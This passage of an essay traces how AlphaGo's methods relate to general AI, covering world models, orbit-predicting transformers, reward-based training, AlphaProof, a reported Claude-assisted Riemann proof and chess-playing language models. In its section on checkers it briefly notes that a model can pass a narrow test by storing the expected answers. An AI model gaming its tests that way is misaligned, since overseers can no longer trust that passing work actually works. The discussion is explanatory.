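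*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, which learns a model of Minecraft from recordings and practises inside the model. This works only if the model is accurate. Earlier models of Minecraft would add structures that the player had never built, and Dreamer 4 simulates the game much better. However, when it plays the real game, a series of prompts guides it through intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds, so it has to work out how to do each task but not which tasks are worth doing.

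Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a written description, and a person or program can then move around in it. Willison (2024), a programmer, described an earlier generated world in which the landscape was replaced by a new one whenever the player looked up at the sky. Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier images and stays consistent for several minutes, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. Actions in its worlds are mostly limited to moving around, although users can also request events such as a change in the weather. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) adds that it can't reproduce real places accurately and has trouble with interactions between several agents.

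*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced an experimental version of Genie 3 for American subscribers in January 2026. Waymo adopted the model a month later as the basis for a specialised world model, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*.

SIMA 2 is an agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds. DeepMind built it on Gemini, so its user can state a goal in ordinary language. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the agent comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor across a range of games. DeepMind says the agent breaks goals down into steps and copes with games outside its training, as reported in eWeek's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 Brings Gemini Into 3D Games*. AlphaGo never had to decide what the steps should be. SIMA 2 still struggles with tasks that need long plans, and its memory is short, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest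 AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*.

Success in such worlds is hard to translate into success outside them. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at NYU, said in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". His remark doesn't fit a simple scale that runs from easy games to a hard real world.

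### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A system can predict part of the world extremely well without learning the laws behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

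Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. The network had to predict each planet's next position from its previous ones. It became very good at this. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned related tasks. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved, which together make up its *state*. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a quantity calculated from the state. They further trained, or *fine-tuned*, a copy of the network on each dataset and looked at its predictions for other orbits. A network that relied on this Newtonian state would make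 similar predictions for orbits with similar states. This one often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

In another test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity and had a program search for a simple formula that matched its answers. The true formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the sun's mass. Three of the five left out distance altogether. The task was possible, because a simple method that received the true states led to Newton's law in all five samples.

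Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the team fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged. It had learned enough of the position for its original task. That is sensible, and MuZero is designed to do much the same, but it can hurt performance when the task changes. Pretraining still helped on another new task, judging which colour had more pieces. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the same type of network without pretraining.

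#### Objections and later experiments

Fine-tuning may have damaged what it was meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, using a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, where 1 would be perfect. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy must have come from the network's processing. The team noticed that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. The network could therefore lower its error without keeping track of distance and speed, and it lost some of its information about both.

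The network contained more information about physics than Vafa and colleagues' test could detect, but a probe doesn't show that the network can use that information. Losing information about distance while learning to calculate forces would still be a serious problem.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the original network's failure to how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, and the network never learned the accurate map of space it needed to work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary numbers, and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

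Even then, the result depended on how many past positions a network received. With 100, the quantities that describe an ellipse could be read almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less so. With only two, the force became almost perfectly readable, and the ellipse quantities were less so. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because they show where the planet is and how it is moving. The network that received 100 positions was closer to Kepler's account and also made better predictions, so training for accurate predictions did not favor Newton's account. The researchers obtained that account by restricting the input, which they knew to do because they already knew the physics.

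Video models are a more encouraging case. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Training rewarded the models for matching the videos and did not state any law of physics. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one (7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°). Five of the six models reproduced this effect, although by the team's measure it made up less than 1% of the movement in training.

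Four of the five models could do so only after seeing two seconds of the lamp already swinging. When Li and colleagues showed the models a single image of a lamp held to one side, only the fifth usually made it swing correctly. In another model's video, the lamp hung motionless at an angle. A model can evidently learn how a system moves and still fail to recognise the system's state from a picture, and asking whether it has a world model does not distinguish between these two abilities.

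### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has long argued that language models lack an adequate world model. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he writes that an intelligent agent has to predict the results of its actions, in detail for the next second and more roughly for the next day. Children learn much of this by watching and handling things. Most of what they learn isn't written down, so he doubts that a system could learn it from text.

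LeCun's remedy is a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, leaving out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant. For example, someone crossing a road has to predict how the cars will move but can ignore the leaves on the trees. His design also includes a "configurator", which adjusts the world model to the task at hand. He has continued to work on the idea. In *The Next Generation of World Models*, the investor Seseri mentions his recent release of a system called LeWorldModel.

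Vafa and colleagues' results seem to support him. They also gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining positions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models have since had stronger successors.

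Work from 2026 answers part of LeCun's case. Li and colleagues' video models learned a subtle law of motion by learning to generate video, which weakens the suspicion that such training teaches only how things look. This doesn't show that text alone would be enough, but companies no longer train their leading models on text alone. Gemini also processes images, and as part of SIMA 2 it chooses actions in three-dimensional worlds. Language models can also write a simulation of an unfamiliar game for a search algorithm to use. LeCun could fairly reply that the images and the search are additions of the sort he asked for. His argument is strong against a model trained only on text, but it applies much less to systems that combine a language model with other components. The open question for those systems is how good their world models are, and SIMA 2's trouble with long plans suggests that they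 still needed considerable improvement in late 2025.

### Physical subject matter and chosen representations

The contrast between Go and the physical world combines two distinctions: whether a system deals with something abstract or physical, and whether its designers fixed how it represents its subject or left that to the system. AlphaGo deals with an abstract game and has a fixed representation. A doctor with a fainting patient differs from it in both respects, so comparing the two can't show which distinction matters, but looking at systems in between can.

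| | Designers fixed the representation | The reasoner chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract subject** | AlphaGo, with stones on a grid | A mathematician who turns a question about knots into one about polynomials |
| **Physical subject** | AlphaFold, with the positions of atoms; GraphCast, with numbers in cells | A doctor who considers a patient's heart, his medicines and his breakfast |

AlphaFold and GraphCast deal with the physical world but work similarly to AlphaGo. People decided what they should represent, and training made them very good at prediction within those limits. The mathematician's subject is as abstract as Go, but she has to find a useful way of looking at it, and no list of legal moves contains the idea of using polynomials. Bensinger's argument therefore depends mainly on the choice of representation and little on whether the subject is physical.

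Physical subject matter still makes problems harder, but researchers have often overcome the difficulties for one subject at a time, while deciding themselves what the system should represent.

The choice of how to describe a problem also comes in degrees. AlphaGo's designers fixed its inputs, its possible actions and its goal. MuZero and DreamerV3 learn which features to keep in their hidden states, although people still supply the inputs and the rewards. SIMA 2 can also divide a goal into steps. These differences suggest a range of systems rather than two separate kinds, although none of these systems has the doctor's freedom to abandon one description of a problem and start on another.

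Suppose a city wants to know whether a storm will flood its underground stations. An engineer might begin with the weather forecast, then check the height of the river, then ask when anyone last cleared the drains. GraphCast can help with the forecast, and a finer grid might help more, but it would still not be able to identify the drains as something to check. A system that could work out for itself which questions to ask beyond the weather would be better evidence of progress towards AGI, even if its forecasts were worse.

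## Whether AlphaGo's methods carried over to general systems

Of today's systems, a language model is the most likely to connect a storm forecast with a blocked drain, because people have written about both. Language models are not enlarged versions of AlphaGo, but several of AlphaGo's makers believe that general systems need its methods. One of them, David Silver, has raised more than a billion dollars to show that a general system can be built almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

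### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest case for AlphaGo's approach. It suggests that every ability we associate with intelligence serves the single aim of getting as much reward as possible from an environment. A squirrel that wants to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them, so it doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill.

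Go is one of Silver and colleagues' main examples. Researchers had long treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had trouble fitting the solutions together. AlphaZero had only the goal of winning, and it learned all of these as parts of one skill. The same method produced different abilities in chess. Silver and colleagues argue that in an environment as rich as the natural world, the method could produce many more, "and perhaps ultimately all abilities associated with intelligence". They don't think the choice of reward matters much. In their view, even a machine that earned a point for every round pebble it collected would eventually have reason to study tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

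This is the same-algorithm claim with most of the emphasis on the environment. Learning about tides would help the pebble collector because its environment includes them, but AlphaGo's environment consists only of the game of Go.

"Reward Is Enough" makes one claim about perfect reward maximisers and another about real ones, and the two need different support. If collecting the most pebbles requires persuading people, then a system that collects the most pebbles can persuade people, which is close to true by definition. The claim that a machine learning by trial and error would get that far in practice is a much riskier conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how much experience it would need. A robot that starts by moving its arms at random will not set up a pebble-collecting company by chance, and until it has done something similar, it cannot learn from its rewards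 that companies are useful.

Herbert Roitblat's reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it is repeated instead of supported with specific evidence. This criticism is fair when applied to the claim about perfect maximisers. AlphaZero is specific evidence for the conjecture about learning, though only from board games.

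Other critics accept the importance of reward but object to its being *scalar*, meaning a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply, and *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a related post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), both make this objection. Suppose a kitchen robot earns 8 points one evening for a spotless floor and loses 3 for a broken plate. The next evening it earns 5 for a fairly clean floor and breaks nothing. Both evenings score 5. If the owner then decides that plates matter twice as much, a robot that kept separate records can work out that the evenings are now worth 2 and 5, but a robot that kept only the totals has to learn again. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can represent a weighted mixture of aims, but somebody has to choose the weights. The objection seems more important for whether an AGI would do what people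 want than for whether reward could produce one.

Silver and colleagues also considered the worry that a reward carries too little information to learn from. They answered that an agent can use other signals too, for instance by learning to predict what it will observe next. This is a large concession, because pretraining also consists of prediction. If most of what a system knows comes from prediction, reward may be enough to set its goal but not for it to learn about the world.

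### Breadth came from text

Four years later, two of the same authors, Silver and Sutton, listed the successes of reinforcement learning in simulation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), including backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and the cooling of data centres. But they acknowledged that these agents "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with one exact reward and open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models got further because they learned from human writing, which contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. Researchers largely gave up on learning from experience and turned to human data.

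*Reward is enough* warned that learning from recorded data might work only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. This may well be right, but it is less of a limitation than it sounds, because most problems people have are ones that others have already solved and written about.

Reinforcement learning came back as a later stage of training, at first with rewards based on people's ratings. Silver and Sutton think this limits what a model can learn, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. AlphaGo's move 37 fits their argument. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, as Hassabis recalls in his anniversary essay. If AlphaGo had been rewarded according to their ratings instead of for winning, training would have discouraged the move.

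### Training on answers that a program can check

Some questions let a language model have a reward like AlphaGo's. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that a program can check automatically, such as a won game, a correct answer or a valid proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this kind of training in early 2025 with its model R1. Its researchers wrote, in a passage that Silver and Sutton quote, that given the right incentives the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". In a simple form, the training works like this:

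1. Developers take a pretrained language model and collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. An attempt contains some working, which can be very long, and a final answer.
3. The program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0.
4. Training adjusts the connection strengths so that attempts that scored above the group's average become more likely, working included, and attempts that scored below it become less likely.
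5. The adjusted model makes the next round of attempts.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it, and these differences determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

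This is why the pretraining had to come first. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. A network with random connection strengths would pick word fragments blindly from a list of, say, 100,000. If the correct answer is three fragments long, the network's chance of writing it is one in 10¹⁵, even if it writes only the answer and no working, so it would keep scoring zero almost indefinitely.

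AlphaGo Zero started from random connection strengths, which was possible because every game of self-play has a winner, even when both players play badly. Its opponent also improved along with it, whereas developers who train a model on maths problems have to keep finding harder ones as the model improves.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Language model with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from** | Random connection strengths | Pretraining on text |
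| **Practises on** | Games against itself | Problems that people or programs supply |
| **Reward** | Win or loss | Correct or incorrect |
| **Trains towards** | The moves its search preferred, and the winner | Its own better attempts |
| **Looks ahead by** | Tree search | Writing out its working |

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. The five steps above include no separate search, so the model learns only from its own more successful attempts. The model's written working does some of what a search would do, because the model can try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. Silver and Sutton observe that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm this way, by adding text to what it has already written. But unlike AlphaGo's tree, the model keeps no count of how often each approach has succeeded unless it happens to write one down.

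Both methods reward every step in a successful sequence, including mistakes. If a model makes two errors that cancel out and gets the right answer, training makes both errors slightly more likely. Similarly, when AlphaGo Zero won a game despite a bad move, training pushed up its value estimate for the position after that move. Over many games or problems, these effects mostly average out, because errors lead to failure more often than to success.

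### Tree search on text

DeepSeek's researchers also tried a method much closer to AlphaGo's. They had the model divide its answers into steps, judged unfinished answers with a value model, and used tree search to look for solutions. They then trained both models on what the search found and repeated the process. In their paper on R1, they list this method among their unsuccessful attempts and give two reasons.

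One difficulty is that text has far more possible continuations than Go. Ten moves of Go allow about 10²⁴ sequences, while ten word fragments from a list of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰ and may not even finish a sentence. The team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but the search could then end on an approach that was better than similar ones without being the best overall.

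The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation, because a language model gives nearly all of those sequences a negligible probability, just as AlphaGo's policy network does with most legal moves. The continuations that remain may be a bigger problem, because two of them can mean the same thing. Different moves in Go put stones on different points, but "Let x be the number of apples" and "Call the number of apples x" are separate branches of the tree with the same meaning, and a search that explores both wastes half its effort.

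The other reason is that a good value model is hard to train. The value model guides every step of the search, so when it misjudges an unfinished answer, the search follows worse lines and the next round of training uses them. AlphaGo's team had trouble with this too, but self-play could supply as many new games as they needed, each with a winner. The value of a partial solution is less clear. The solution may lack a single idea, and then its value depends almost entirely on whether the model will produce that idea.

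DeepSeek's researchers failed to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's central loop, in which search and the network improve each other. They reported that search with an already trained value model could still improve a model's answers at the time of use. Because this was one team testing one design, the result is better evidence that the loop is hard to transfer than that it cannot be transferred.

Hassabis's essay suggests that others have had more success. He says an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini for difficult problems, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "using an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models reason with some of the techniques of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't say which techniques, and "inspired by" could cover anything from a full tree search to comparing several attempts. He also has an obvious reason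 to stress what AlphaGo and Gemini have in common, because he heads the company that made both and wrote the essay for AlphaGo's anniversary.

### A model proposes and a program checks

Tree search has worked better in formal mathematics. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

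In a Lean proof, the list of statements that remain to be proved is somewhat like a board position. Each step changes the list by exact rules, and Lean rejects illegal steps. For example, to prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, someone might choose the step called induction. Lean then replaces the statement with two new ones: that the formula holds for the first number, and that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. The proof is complete when the list is empty. AlphaProof's network suggests steps and estimates how promising a position is, and its search tries sequences of steps, as AlphaGo's search tries sequences of moves.

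AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, according to Silver and Sutton, and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, the first AI systems to do so. However, people had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on some of them, whereas human contestants have nine hours in total.

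AlphaGo's search works outside games when the steps are formal. But a year later Gemini Deep Think did better, and it wrote its solutions in ordinary language. A general-purpose model with a different origin had overtaken AlphaProof, a specialist system and AlphaGo's most direct descendant, perhaps with the help of related techniques. If AlphaGo were a small version of AGI, one might have expected AlphaProof to become the general system.

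AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, applies a looser version of the idea to computer code. A language model suggests changes to a program. An automatic test runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further suggestions. As in AlphaGo, one component proposes and another evaluates. But AlphaEvolve has no tree of moves, and it doesn't need a value network to estimate how good a program is because it can run the program and test it directly.

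AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Removing one multiplication matters because large matrices can be divided into small ones, so the reduction can repeat many times, and most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out the formulas, without understanding how the system found it.

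A much larger case followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct after running it through several independent checkers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude developed much of the argument, some of it beyond Alpöge's own command of the mathematics.

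Press accounts of the proof describe a person working with a language model, not an AlphaGo-style tree search. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of a checker than for AlphaGo's way of using one. Like any language model, Claude can make mistakes, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out, and no human could have checked 17 million lines for them.

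### What a checker restores, and what it leaves out

Lean gives mathematics several of the features that made Go tractable. Each step has exactly one result, it is clear when a proof is complete, and failed attempts use only computing time. A system can therefore practise on a vast scale without anyone marking its work. Tests do some of this for programming, since they show whether a finished program works, but they don't identify which line is wrong.

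A checker tests only what someone has specified. If a program meant to sort any list is tested on only three short ones, a model can pass by storing the three answers. Mathematicians face a similar problem even with Lean, which will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Before anyone could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two separate tools had to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis.

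A proof can also be correct without explaining much. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that no human yet fully understood this one, and said he found this "slightly unsatisfying". The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Shortening a proof can again be scored automatically, because a program can count the lines and confirm that the theorem is the same, but no program can yet confirm that the shorter proof is more enlightening.

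The same limit applies to Hassabis's test for true creativity. He thinks a real AGI would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just find a new strategy in Go as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo couldn't attempt this. A language model can propose many new games, but a person or program has to recognise a good one. Part of that could be automated. Self-play programs could learn each game, and if new versions kept finding ways to beat earlier ones, the game would have some depth. A short rulebook might serve as a rough measure of elegance. Neither test would show whether people would still want to study the game centuries later, and with Go it took centuries to find that out.

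Much valuable work cannot be checked by a program in the way a proof can. Examples include inventing a game, choosing a city's flood defences and weighing the causes of the First World War. A language model can still do such work because its training text shows how people do it, but the training most like AlphaGo's cannot directly make the model better at it. Skills learned on checkable problems might help, and the section on games and general ability covers the evidence for such transfer.

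### Reward from the world itself

Silver and Sutton's remedy is to reward agents for measurable results in the world. The agents would learn continuously over months or years, and act through instruments and computers as well as conversation. A health assistant told to "improve my fitness" might get a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. A separate neural network would choose and combine these measurements, and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. Because the reward can change with the user's wishes, this design partly answers critics who say that one number is not enough.

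Checking answers against real-world results is slow, though. If a health assistant had a million users, and each tried one recommendation a month, it would take more than eight years to collect a hundred million results, the number of proofs that AlphaProof generated. Those results would also be far less clear than a valid proof, since people's heart rates change for many reasons. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, noting that drugs still need real trials however clever the design. They count the slowness as a possible safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They also propose that an agent should learn a world model and plan with it, which would save many real trials but make progress depend on the model's accuracy.

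Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia, one of his investors, describes a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitating people.

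That is a bolder bet than the one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where Silver and Sutton hoped to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth that came from human data. Even AlphaProof, one of their best examples, started with a language model and 100,000 human proofs. Without these, a superlearner would face the same problem as a random network that never earns a reward, unless its environment offered rewards easy enough for a beginner to earn. Sequoia says that it will learn "in a world built to teach it", which may be the intended solution. The people who build that world will then have to decide many of the things that the rules of Go fixed for AlphaGo, and the system will still have to move from simulation to reality, which earlier agents of this kind did not do.

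Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted that it had no established product at the time. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The company confirmed the appointments. It doesn't seem to have published any results yet, so its valuation reflects what investors expect of the method and isn't evidence that the method works.

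### Which parts carried over

AlphaGo's components have had very different fates in general systems.

| In AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero | In later general systems |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a clear result | Widely used, after pretraining, on problems that a program can check |
| A policy network that suggests moves | A language model does this job, with knowledge that comes mostly from text |
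| A value network that judges unfinished games | Hard to reproduce for text; a program that scores finished attempts often replaces it |
| Tree search | Successful in formal proofs; DeepSeek's attempt on ordinary text failed |
| Learning from a random start | Not used; Ineffable Intelligence hopes to revive it |

General systems also needed knowledge of many subjects and the ability to take on a new task from a description in words, which AlphaGo never had and which pretraining gave them. Developers then had to collect problems and write programs to check the answers, whereas the rules of Go already determine who wins.

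This history fits the view that AlphaGo had some of the parts of a general system much better than the view that it was a small AGI. Developers built the general systems by training models on text, not by enlarging AlphaGo, and afterwards added a kind of learning that AlphaGo had used. Language models could already write poems and summarise contracts before they had any training on verifiable rewards, so their breadth cannot have come from that training. It has mainly made them better at difficult problems with definite answers.

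AlphaGo also deserves only part of the credit for the methods that did carry over. TD-Gammon had used self-play more than twenty years earlier, and chess programs had searched trees of moves for even longer. AlphaGo showed how much these techniques could achieve when combined with large neural networks, which probably encouraged people to try them elsewhere. But it would have had much the same influence if its algorithm had been useless outside games and its success had only persuaded people to invest in reinforcement learning.

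Whether AlphaGo's algorithm would produce AGI in a rich enough world is still open, because nobody has run it in one. Ineffable Intelligence may come closest to testing this. If its superlearner excelled in many simulated worlds but needed fresh training for each, it would be a more impressive AlphaZero. If it learned chemistry or carpentry without any human examples, and then picked up an unrelated trade with much less practice, the view that game-playing systems are small versions of general intelligence would be much more credible than it is now.

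## Whether skill at games and general ability go together

AlphaGo's victory impressed people partly because they associate strength at chess or Go with a good mind. But AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol without being capable at other things, which suggests that game skill and general ability need not go together in machines, though it is only one program. Language models play games and do much else, so researchers can use them to test whether the two abilities rise together and whether practice at games makes a model better at anything else.

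### Chess players

Among people, the association is real but weak. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined the results of earlier studies that had measured both. They express the link as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Chess skill had a correlation of:

- 0.25 with short-term memory;
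- 0.24 with fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems;
- 0.24 with processing speed;
- 0.22 with acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

If chess skill and reasoning ability both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that the stronger of two randomly chosen players is also the better reasoner about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

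Chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19). The correlation was weakest for visuospatial ability (0.13), which is odd because chess players picture pieces on a board. In samples of ranked players, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14, and they concluded that cognitive ability matters most for young or weaker players. This may be partly because people who find chess very hard tend to give it up, so those who remain differ less in ability and more in how much they have practised.

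Chess players also score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, according to a meta-analysis that Sala and Gobet (2017) summarise in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. With a difference of that size, a random player would outscore a random non-player about 64% of the time. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found a significant difference on one. If the measures were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 75% chance of at least one significant result. But with groups this small, a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance on a given measure only about a third of the time, so the study is weak evidence either way.

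None of this shows whether chess improves the mind or whether people with good minds take up chess. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to some children and not to others. But children in a chess course also get an enthusiastic teacher, a break from ordinary lessons and perhaps a belief that the course will make them cleverer, any of which could raise their test scores. To account for this, researchers can use an *active control group*, which gets the same things from lessons in something else.

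The paper *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two experiments in which the active control groups learned draughts or Go. The children who learned chess did not do significantly better at maths than the others. Sala and Gobet also found that, across studies of chess, music and memory training, those with better controls showed smaller apparent benefits to unrelated skills.

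General ability seems to help people learn chess, but learning chess does little to improve it. Chollet's argument that chess skill is good evidence of a person's intelligence depends only on the first claim. Neither claim applies to AlphaGo, which learned Go without using a general ability.

### Language models at the chessboard

Chess engines are the clearest case of game skill without general ability. Stockfish passed a rating of 3,700 in 2025, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, but it can only play chess.

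Language models showed the opposite combination. In August 2025 Google and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a joke from the launch announcement that the models played games "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. For the first ranking, each pair of models played at least 40 matches, according to Chessdom. The models received the position as text and had no tools, and no program checked that a move was legal before they submitted it.

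By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement over the previous generation and says the models' written reasoning mentions piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Google runs the arena and makes both leading models, though the results of the games are easy to check. The ratings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how close a model is to Stockfish. They also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

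Some of the difficulty may come from keeping track of the pieces. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Opus made a legal move only 8% of the time, but 73% of the time when it also received a list of the legal moves. This is weak evidence, because the document names "Claude.ai" as its author and shows no sign of review. Something else must also be going wrong, possibly in the test itself, since the model still made an illegal move 27% of the time even with the list.

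Training on a game can make up for a lack of general ability. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on chess, and its play came close to that of much larger reasoning models. We therefore can't tell from a good chess score whether a language model is broadly capable or has just had a lot of training on chess.

The separation between skill at games and general ability still holds completely for engines. It has narrowed for language models, though none of these results shows one matching an engine. It also depends on which tools the model may use. A language model that can write and run code could write a chess program or download Stockfish, and then play far better than it does unaided. AlphaGo had no comparable way to make up for the abilities it lacked.

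### Why language models' scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this pattern. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test taker and each *benchmark* (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test.

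They usually report how much of the variation in scores a single factor can account for. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest factor's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated tests the share is 1/5, or 20%. With five tests that correlate at 0.71, it is (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or about 77%.

Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that the general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in human samples. For language models, they found 66%. Their sample had 591 models and 12 benchmarks (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). An earlier paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), also found mostly positive correlations, averaging 0.56, but needed three factors to describe them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation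 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 newer models and 10 benchmarks, and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation.

Krakauer got the highest figure, 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks. Part of that reflects progress over time. The newer models in the sample are better at everything than the older ones, which would produce a strong correlation even between unrelated abilities. When he removed the trend with release date, the figure fell to 77%.

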